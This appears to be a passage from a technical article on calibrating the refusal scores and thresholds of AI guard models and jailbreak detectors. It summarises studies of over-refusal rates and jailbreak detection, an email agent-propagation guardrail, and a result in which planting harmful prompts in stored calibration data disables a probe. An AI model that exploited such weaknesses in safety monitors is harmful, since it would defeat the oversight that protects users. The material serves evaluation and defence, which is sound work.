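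The prior odds are the odds of refusal before seeing the score. They are 1,000/379, or 2.64, in the test set and 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, in the company's traffic, so the correction divides all odds by about 129. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which the correction reduces to 0.070, a probability of about 6.5%. At that score, the model wrongly refuses about 14 requests for each one it rightly refuses.

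To refuse only requests that probably need refusing, the company has to set the threshold at 0.992 instead of 0.5. To refuse only those with at least a 0.9 true chance of needing it, the company has to set the threshold at 0.9991, which the 16-bit format described earlier would round to 1.

Even an ideal classifier needs this correction, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates with simulated data. The correction doesn't fix errors the score already has. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the base rate changes. For example, the score might have been overconfident on the test set, with a true chance of 0.75 at a score of 0.9. The right figure for the company would then be 2.3%, not 6.5%. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to about 4,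 but the odds are still three times too high.

The company also has to know its base rate. An algorithm by Saerens and colleagues estimates the new base rate from unlabelled cases, but it assumes calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks generally don't produce. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found that the algorithm works very well if one recalibrates the probabilities first (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019).

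### When the harmless requests are different

The formula assumes that only the base rate changes and the requests within each class look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. The assumption fails for ordinary traffic because all 379 answerable requests in CoCoNot's test set are contrast prompts, whereas most harmless requests to a chat assistant are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Few of those would score near 0.9.

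Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests that should be refused score about 0.9, along with 11 of the 379 contrast prompts. Among 100,000 everyday requests, 2,000 need refusal, and about 200 of those should score 0.9. If the other 98,000 scored like the contrast prompts, about 2,840 of them would also score 0.9, which gives roughly the 6.5% calculated above. But if only one in 20 resembled a contrast prompt and the rest scored near zero, about 140 would score 0.9. The chance that a request scoring 0.9 needs refusal would then be almost 60%, which is closer to the uncorrected 90% than to the corrected 6.5%.

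The requests that need refusal can also change, for instance if users disguise them more carefully than the test set's writers did. If the company rewrites its policy, the right label for the same request may change, and adjusting for the base rate can't correct for that.

### Thresholds set on one kind of harmless text

Developers can avoid relying on the base rate by choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of harmless prompts, such as 5%. This false positive rate stays the same however many harmful requests arrive, but it depends on which harmless prompts the developer used to set the threshold.

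In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds carry over to real users. They used four detectors that use a chat model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks, and a fifth that measures only how unusual the text is. For each of four chat models, they set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts that people had sent to real chatbots.

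A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. Another, GradSafe, flagged between 7.8% and 30.4%. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5%.

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, the true rate could reach about 9% by chance, but most combinations exceeded that too. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the result, because ToxicChat samples of the same size gave MTK a lower false positive rate than Dolly did. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Some of the excess on WildChat could still come from wrong labels, since software was used to identify its harmless prompts.

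A more likely cause is that Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. MTK and one other detector also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they may have given these prompts unusually low scores. A developer who sets a refusal threshold on prompts similar to the training data risks the same mistake.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought the false positive rates close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For MTK on Llama 2, the average detection rate across 12 jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged far more harmless prompts than intended.

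A small change in a threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches when the attacker appends a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

#### From no false alerts to 69

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), a change of template alone disrupted a threshold. Xiao tested a guardrail meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents by email. The guardrail measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the emails the agent has read, and raises an alert if the overlap is high. But users also have good reasons to ask for copied text, such as a quotation.

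Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and chose a threshold for each model that would allow at most three false alerts. Neither threshold produced any. On 192 new replies per model, with different request templates and source formats, the same thresholds produced 15 false alerts for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%).

The zeros were weak evidence because Xiao had chosen the thresholds to give almost no alerts on those same replies, which came from only 24 templates. The templates and source formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase. Half the tasks called for quotation or template reuse, so an ordinary inbox would probably produce fewer false alerts.

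At the stricter threshold, the guardrail also caught only one of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a working malicious instruction, down from 11 at the default threshold of 0.5.

### After an update to the model

A threshold can also fail when the model changes but the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's hidden states to score how harmful a prompt is. They trained each probe on one version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with another version and kept the probe and threshold the same.

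Their main results cover 18 tests of 16 updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group. In the second group, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the 18 tests. The changes are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | Change in false positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
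|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 times | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 times | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 times | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

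In the worst case, the update from Mistral's base model to its instruct model, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruct model instead halved the number of harmful prompts the probe caught. The AUROC barely changed in either case.

This can happen when all the scores shift. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that it flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new average and flags about 9%. The AUROC doesn't change, because the prompts are still in the same order. With a 5% target, the same shift raises the false positive rate to 26%, about five times the target instead of nine. In the actual tests, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted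 for most of the changes in the false positive rate.

The two groups of tests differ in prompt formatting as well as in the kind of update. Most tests in the first group compare a base model with its chat version, and all of them give both models plain text without the usual chat formatting. The second group mostly uses chat models with their own formatting. Shire and Kim therefore can't say whether the step from base model to chat model is riskier than a later update. The rate doubled in two tests in the second group, and in both of them the prompt formatting changed along with the model.

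#### Which checks notice

A developer who monitors only the AUROC would probably miss the problem. Shire and Kim applied a published rule under which a probe is out of date when its AUROC falls too far, and no probe met that criterion in any of the 18 tests. They also compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and model layer from the first group, counting a combination as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

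| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Any change in the distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False positive rate estimated from the average and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The last two checks work best, and they need no new labels. The developer only has to keep the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold and score them again with the updated model. Resetting the threshold on those prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine tests of the first group.

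However, the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A probe is separate from the model it reads, but a refusal token's probability is part of the model's output. An update could retrain the token with the rest of the model, so its scores might move more or less than a probe's. The same check would work for a refusal token, because it needs only the scores of a fixed set of prompts.

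### The same requests in another script

One model can receive very different kinds of text on the same day. Arabic speakers, for example, write in Modern Standard Arabic, regional dialects, and Arabizi, which uses Latin letters. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in each of several written forms.

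| Model | Harmful prompts refused, Standard Arabic | Harmful prompts refused, Arabizi | Harmless prompts refused, Standard Arabic | Harmless prompts refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

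A lower threshold for Arabizi would not be enough to fix this, because all five models became worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their sensitivity, $d'$, calculated from these rates, falls from between 2.6 and 3.1 in Standard Arabic to between 0.3 and 1.7 in Arabizi. Fanar also became more reluctant to refuse anything, which a lower threshold could correct.

Measurement problems probably exaggerate the drop from 86.2% to 22.9%. GPT-4o mini produced the Arabizi prompts, and reviewers rated only 22 of a sample of 30 as natural or mostly natural. The automated judge of refusals was right on 77.5% of the Arabizi replies that people checked, compared with 90% for Standard Arabic. The judge's errors are too few to explain a drop that large.

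Results can differ as much between two test sets in the same language. On AraSafe, a benchmark of 12,077 human-written prompts, mostly in Standard Arabic, Fanar refused 74.7% of the harmful prompts and 28.8% of the harmless ones. On the smaller test set in the table, it refused 93.3% and 5.8%. A user who relied on the smaller set would underestimate the rate of wrong refusals on AraSafe by a factor of about five.

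The random seed, which determines details of training such as the order of the examples, mattered much less. Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times with different seeds, aiming for it to refuse at least 90% of AraSafe's harmful prompts. Four models met the target every time, and Fanar met it twice, averaging 89.95%. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.1 percentage points for any model, so the seed affects whether a model meets the target only when the model is very close to it.

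Zbib and colleagues also set thresholds on an internal refusal signal in each model. The best threshold was 0.38 for Llama and 61.6 for Fanar because the signals have different scales. Refusal probabilities all run from 0 to 1, but the comparisons of guard models showed that the same probability can mean different things in different models.

### Ranking outlasts calibration

Privacy rules sometimes prevent a company from reading its users' requests, so it can't label them to check whether a threshold still works. To try to solve this problem, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is right. They used 13 safety and security datasets, each time training the estimator on all but one and testing it on the one left out.

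Faulkner and colleagues paired five kinds of estimator with three guards. The best estimator, based on Microsoft's Phi-4, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 for distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, depending on the guard. But its calibration error was between 0.206 and 0.230, and no pairing had an error below 0.206. They conclude that the estimators keep their ranking ability on unfamiliar data even when their calibration is poor. Most do, but the weakest had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than guessing.

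Ranking verdicts by score can still be useful. A company that accepted only the highest-scoring verdicts could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of all verdicts with an error rate of 15%, whereas accepting every verdict would give an error rate of 33% to 44%. However, Faulkner and colleagues found the cutoff for a 15% error rate by using the labels of the test data, which a company in this position doesn't have. They advise against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy, and recommend choosing cutoffs from tested results.

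### What OpenAI tells its users

Some suppliers warn users that scores may change. OpenAI's moderation service rates text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence. The company says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block content.

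The guide describes a score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category, but does not state that 0.8 means an 80% chance. It gives no dates for upgrades and no estimate of how much they might change the scores. A developer who blocks everything scoring above 0.8 for violence could therefore wrongly block more content after an upgrade, without warning and without having changed anything. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of harmless messages would reveal the change, as it did in most of Shire and Kim's tests.

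## Which repairs work, and what do they guarantee?

Rescaling a refusal probability usually improves its calibration only slightly, and sometimes makes it worse. Setting the threshold using requests known to be harmless mathematically guarantees a limit on wrong refusals, but not on failures to refuse harmful requests. To limit both kinds of error, a user needs either a score that ranks requests better or two thresholds and a way to handle requests that score between them.

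### Rescaling the score

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of rescaling guard models' scores without retraining the guards. All three are cases of one formula, where $s$ is the original probability of "unsafe" and $s'$ the new one:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} - b$$

Contextual calibration needs no examples. The user sends the guard a blank message, such as a single space, and records the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe". For every later request, the user divides each of the guard's two probabilities by the matching one from the blank message, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the formula, $t$ is 1 and $b$ is the log-odds of "unsafe" for the blank message, so a blank message scores 0.5.

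Batch calibration works in the same way, except that the user divides by the guard's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled requests.

Temperature scaling needs labelled requests. The user tries different values of $t$, with $b$ fixed at 0, and keeps the one that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the labels. Suppose every score is 0.95 or 0.05, and the guard's verdicts are right 80% of the time. The best temperature is then about 2.1, which turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.05 into 0.20.

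The table shows the average ECE on the seven prompt datasets, before and after each repair.

| Guard | Original | Contextual | Batch | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 16.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 21.7% | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.8% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
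| WildGuard | 14.4% | 24.1% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, because it lowered the average ECE for every guard except WildGuard. It fails on WildGuard because that model gave a blank message a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and raises an original score of 1% to 67%. This improves calibration on datasets with only harmful prompts but makes it much worse on others. On ToxicChat, where 87% of the prompts are safe, WildGuard's ECE rose from 19.8% to 39.0%.

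Contextual calibration treats any departure from 0.5 on a blank message as bias. A blank message is harmless, so WildGuard's low score was correct, but the method adjusted for it as if it were an error. The averages also make the method look better than it is for other guards. On OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe, it raised the ECE of five of the six guards, including Llama Guard 2's, which rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. Most everyday requests are harmless too, so users should be wary of this repair.

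Batch calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) for all six guards. It assumes that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely on average over the batch, which is badly wrong when nearly all the requests are of one kind. On the harmful prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, it raised Aegis-Guard-Defensive's ECE from 9.7% to 43.0%. On a batch of everyday requests, it would make the opposite error, raising the "unsafe" scores until they averaged about one half.

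Temperature scaling did the least harm on prompts, but it improved calibration only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the datasets, including XSTest itself, which accounts for nearly three quarters of Llama Guard's improvement. On the other six datasets, Llama Guard's average ECE fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

For replies, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, but raised that of MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine, including MD-Judge, whose average rose to 33.3%. No method brought any guard's average ECE below 10% for either prompts or replies.

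A temperature works better when it is fitted on requests similar to those it will be applied to. Liu and colleagues reduced the ECE on WildGuardMix more with a temperature fitted on 100 examples from its training set than with one fitted on XSTest. Each user would need to check Jain and colleagues' temperature of 2 for the refusal token on their own requests.

#### What a temperature cannot change

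Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve ranking. It also cannot correct one topic alone. Suppose a model's scores are right on every topic except opening locks. It gives those questions 0.7, but only 20% of them warrant refusal. Any temperature that lowers 0.7 also changes the scores on the other topics. Even a separate temperature for lock questions could not lower their score to 0.2, because a temperature never moves a score across 0.5.

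Platt scaling, which fits both $t$ and $b$ to labelled examples, can move a score across 0.5. Fitting it to the lock questions alone could correct their average score, but the user would need labels for that topic, and the ranking within the topic would not improve.

### Setting the threshold by an error budget

A user who mainly wants to limit wrong refusals can leave the scores as they are and choose a threshold that only a small share of known harmless requests exceed. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a guarantee for this procedure. If $m$ harmless requests are independent draws from the same population as later harmless requests, and the threshold is the score that a share $q$ of them exceed, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

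$$\text{false positive rate} \;\le\; q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 1,000 requests and 95% confidence, the square root is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000}$, or 0.043. A user who aims for 1% can therefore be sure only that the rate is at most about 5.3%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 requests.

The bound is loose because it holds for every threshold at once. For a single threshold, the binomial distribution gives a much tighter bound. If 10 of the 1,000 harmless requests exceed the threshold, the true rate is at most about 1.7% with 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the user has to raise the threshold until no more than four requests exceed it. With fewer than 299 harmless requests, no threshold can meet the 1% limit at this confidence, even if no request exceeds it.

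#### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a score into a rank among harmless examples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen emails for phishing and spam. For a new email $x$ with score $s(x)$, and $n$ legitimate emails with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the conformal p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

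The system flags the email if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate the user will accept. With 199 legitimate emails and $\alpha = 0.05$, it flags a new email if at most nine of those score as high or higher.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. If the new email is legitimate and exchangeable with the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower the chance of a flag. The scores don't have to be calibrated. A small p-value means only that few legitimate emails score so high, and it is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

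This guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration examples, so an unlucky set can still lead to too many wrong flags. When Bista and colleagues used 100 emails and a target of 1%, the false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With fewer than 99 examples, a system with a 1% target would never flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value would be above 0.01.

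The table compares conformal thresholds with thresholds chosen on an ordinary validation set, again for a target of 1%. Bista and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, for the task and gave the other two models only instructions.

| Model | False positive rate, validation | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, validation | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
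| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling did not change any of the validation results, because it shifts the scores but keeps their order, so the same emails stay above the cutoff. Claude's stated probabilities took only 11 different values and GPT-4o's only 10, so there were few places to put a threshold. GPT-4o's recall was low because the next available cutoff would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three sampled scores per email gave 105 different values and raised GPT-4o's recall under the conformal threshold to 73.2%.

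The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to distinguish a rate of 4% from a rate of 1%. Claude's overshoot therefore probably comes from tied scores, because many legitimate emails scored exactly at the threshold. A user who counts ties carefully might do nearly as well without the conformal method.

Exchangeability fails when the traffic changes, as it did for the detectors whose thresholds were set using Dolly prompts. When the legitimate emails used for calibration came from one collection and those used for testing came from another, BERT's false positive rate was 2.1%.

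#### No promise about missed refusals

A bound on wrong refusals uses only harmless requests, so it gives no information about how harmful requests score. A detector that scores requests at random would satisfy the conformal guarantee at 5% but catch only about 5% of harmful requests.

Real detectors can differ almost as much. Chen and colleagues built several detectors that learn what safe text looks like inside a model and flag anything unusual. On Gemma 4 26B, at the same 5% false positive rate, one of their two methods caught 26.4% of unsafe cases, the other caught 64.2%, and a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 94.2%.

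By the same argument, a user with enough requests that need refusal can set a threshold that limits missed refusals. But this threshold may differ from the one that limits wrong refusals, and if the score ranks requests poorly, no threshold can satisfy both limits.

### Training a score for severity

FlexGuard is meant to improve the ranking itself. Ding and colleagues built it because existing guards performed poorly under some of FlexBench's standards of strictness, even with tuned thresholds. The model writes out its reasoning and then a severity score from 0 to 100.

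To create training data, Ding and colleagues gave another language model a written rubric and had it score examples from two public safety datasets. These scores sometimes contradicted the datasets' own labels, so the team rescaled them to between 0 and 40 for examples labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for those labelled unsafe. A raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one.

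They then trained Qwen3 8B in two stages. It learned to imitate the explanations and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for naming the right category of harm and for giving a score $\hat r$ close to the target $r$. The part of the reward for the score was

$$2 - \frac{4\,\lvert \hat r - r\rvert}{\max(r,\; 100 - r)}$$

The reward falls steadily from 2 for the exact score to −2 for the largest possible error. When an example's target is 50, the model therefore gets the highest reward for writing 50, which encourages it to use the middle of the scale.

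The rubric has five severity tiers, each 20 points wide, so the default cutoffs are 20 for the strict regime, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. If the user has no regime in mind, Ding and colleagues suggest 40. A user with labelled examples can instead pick the cutoff with the highest F1. The table shows the average F1 across the three regimes on FlexBench and the F1 in the worst regime.

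| Guard | Prompts, average | Prompts, worst | Replies, average | Replies, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, default cutoffs | 0.803 | 0.766 | 0.787 | 0.758 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.803 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 0.751 | 0.671 | 0.766 | 0.692 |
| WildGuard, tuned | 0.708 | 0.592 | 0.653 | 0.545 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned | 0.591 | 0.540 | 0.689 | 0.667 |

Even with its default cutoffs, which need no labelled examples from the user, FlexGuard did better on average than binary guards with thresholds tuned for each regime. Tuning FlexGuard's cutoffs helped most in the strict regime for prompts and the loose regime for replies. In the moderate regime, tuning slightly lowered F1 for both prompts and replies.

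Part of this lead may come from the test, because the five-tier rubric used to train FlexGuard also defines the labels in FlexBench, while the other guards were trained on different policies. On public datasets with ordinary safe and unsafe labels, FlexGuard's average F1 on prompts was 0.840, the same as Qwen3Guard's in its loose mode and slightly below the 0.844 of BingoGuard, another guard that predicts severity. FlexGuard scored highest on replies, but only by 0.007.

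A version of FlexGuard that Ding and colleagues trained only on safe and unsafe labels provides better evidence that severity labels matter. With thresholds tuned for each regime, it averaged 0.643 on prompts, against 0.818 for the full FlexGuard. However, it also did much worse than Qwen3Guard, so the comparison may exaggerate what severity labels would add to a strong binary guard.

FlexGuard's scores measure severity, so users who need a probability would have to label examples and measure how often refusal is warranted at each score. Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities, as Yaldiz and colleagues did by changing how they trained the decision token, but most users of a chat assistant cannot retrain it.

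### Sending doubtful requests to a person

With two thresholds, a system can answer requests below the lower one, refuse those above the upper one and send the rest to a person. If the person always decides correctly and each review costs $C_h$, the cheapest choice for a request with a probability $p$ of warranting refusal is

$$\text{answer if } p < \frac{C_h}{C_m}, \qquad \text{refuse if } p > 1 - \frac{C_h}{C_w}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

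At the pharmacy, a missed refusal has a loss of 9 and a wrong refusal has a loss of 1. If a pharmacist's quick look at a question has a loss of 0.3, the assistant should answer when the refusal probability is below 0.033, refuse when it is above 0.7, and send the question to the pharmacist in between. If the loss from a review is 0.9 or more, the assistant should send no questions to the pharmacist, and a single threshold of 0.1 is best.

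Both cutoffs need calibrated probabilities. On the overconfident model from the earlier example, the right raw cutoffs would be about 0.0012 and 0.845.

Users can also set the two thresholds by choosing a maximum rate for each kind of error. The lower threshold limits the share of requests needing refusal that the system answers automatically, and the upper one limits the share of harmless requests that it refuses automatically. This guarantees both limits as long as the traffic stays the same and the reviewers are reliable. The worse the score ranks requests, the more of them fall between the thresholds and have to be read by reviewers.

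Bista and colleagues propose bands based only on legitimate emails. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 go through, those between 0.005 and 0.10 go to an analyst or a specialist, and the system blocks those below 0.005. Their results for BERT show that such bands can waste effort. The review band would contain about 9.4% of legitimate emails but only 0.8% of malicious ones, because BERT puts 99.2% of malicious emails in the blocking band. If 2% of 10,000 emails were malicious, staff would read about 920 legitimate emails to find one or two malicious ones.

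A review band is useful only if the requests in it really are doubtful. Gondil's results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 meet this condition, since the model's less confident predictions were wrong much more often.

When no person is available, a model can decline to answer. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents UniCR, a framework that combines calibration with a penalty for declining. UniCR estimates the probability that an answer is correct from several signals, such as whether repeated answers agree and whether retrieved documents support them. It then applies Chow's rule, which weighs that probability against the penalty and works only if the estimate is calibrated.

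UniCR also lets users set an error budget, such as at most 5% errors among the questions answered. The simple version tries different thresholds on labelled questions and keeps the one that lets the system answer the most questions within the budget. The published formula for the version with a conformal guarantee contains a mistake. With a tolerance of 5%, it sets the threshold so low that the system would answer about 95% of the questions it gets wrong. UniCR addresses only wrong answers, so it offers little help with harmful requests.

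### Correcting the two errors separately

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds without human review. The system lets the model reply, checks whether the reply is a refusal, and then scores the request. Fixed rules handle the clearest requests. For the others, a simple classifier reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, and Platt scaling converts the classifier's output into a score.

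RISA changes a reply only when the score clearly contradicts it. If the model answered and the score is above the refusal threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the model refused and the score is below the lower threshold, RISA has the model try again with extra guidance. It leaves all other replies unchanged, including those to requests that match no rule and look very different from the classifier's training data.

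Chang and colleagues used a conformal method to set the thresholds for three small models, with 75 harmless prompts, 100 harmful ones and a target of at most 5% for each kind of wrong intervention. For Llama 3.2 3B, the thresholds were 0.57 and 0.69. The next table gives refusal rates before and after the correction. The three middle columns are for harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and the last two are for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

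| Model | XSTest, harmful | HarmBench | Do-Not-Answer | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% to 93% | 68% to 90% | 63% to 86% | 26% to 24% | 12% to 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% to 96% | 67% to 98% | 50% to 94% | 4% to 8% | 4% to 14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% to 93% | 77% to 95% | 55% to 92% | 55% to 46% | 7% to 13% |

RISA reduced missed refusals in all nine tests, often substantially. But it increased wrong refusals in four of the six tests on harmless prompts: XSTest for all three models and OR-Bench for Llama. The tests used only 100 harmless XSTest prompts, so some of these increases could be due to chance. Among the changes on harmless prompts, only the rise for Llama on XSTest and the fall for Qwen3 on OR-Bench remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

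Of the two corrections, only the fixed refusal always works, because a model that tries again may refuse again. On OR-Bench, RISA had Qwen3 retry 84 wrongly refused prompts, but only about a quarter of the retries seem to have produced an answer. Llama had refused very few harmless prompts to begin with, so RISA had few wrong refusals to repair and more chances to add new ones.

Llama's results also show that RISA can miss its conformal target. RISA wrongly replaced 12 of the 98 answers Llama had given to harmless XSTest prompts, or 12%, when the target was 5%. XSTest prompts are written to resemble harmful ones, so they may differ from the calibration prompts. A calibration set of 75 is also small enough that RISA could by chance miss the target by several percentage points.

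Raising the refusal threshold would not have fixed the wrong refusals without losing many correct ones. In a separate test, moving it from 0.70 to 0.95 lowered the rate of wrong refusals by at most 3 percentage points and the rate of correct refusals on Do-Not-Answer by 10 to 17 points.

RISA did little damage on ordinary questions. It changed no replies to 1,319 mathematics problems and between 2 and 47 replies to 3,153 science questions, depending on the model. For a general assistant, the gain in correct refusals could well outweigh that damage. A locksmith or a poison helpline, whose ordinary requests resemble XSTest's, would have to weigh that gain against many more wrong refusals.

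### What a user can do

A user with a few hundred labelled requests could proceed as follows.

1. Take the requests at random from real traffic, and label them by the standard the model should follow. If few of them warrant refusal, collect more that do, but use the extra ones only to measure missed refusals.
2. Fit a temperature on about 100 of the random requests. Keep it only if it also lowers the calibration error on other labelled requests.
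3. Calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors, and test it on 200 harmless requests that played no part in the fitting. If no more than four exceed it, the rate of wrong refusals is at most 5% with 95% confidence.
4. Count missed refusals separately. If the model catches all of 30 requests that need refusal, it could still be missing up to 10% of such requests.
5. If one of the two error rates is too high, move the threshold and test it on fresh requests. If no threshold is good enough, send the middle scores to a person or look for a score that ranks requests better.

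A user with no labelled requests cannot check calibration, so they should avoid contextual and batch calibration, which could make it worse without their noticing.

1. Gather 100 past messages that are plainly harmless, and set the threshold just above their highest score. Wrong refusals on similar messages should then stay below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Missed refusals could be at any level.
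2. If missed refusals would be dangerous, begin with a person checking every reply before it goes out, as Bista and colleagues recommend for new systems. Otherwise, have someone check all the refusals and a random sample of the answers.
3. Record each request's score along with the reviewer's verdict. After a few hundred verdicts, the user has enough labels to test the threshold and, if necessary, change it.
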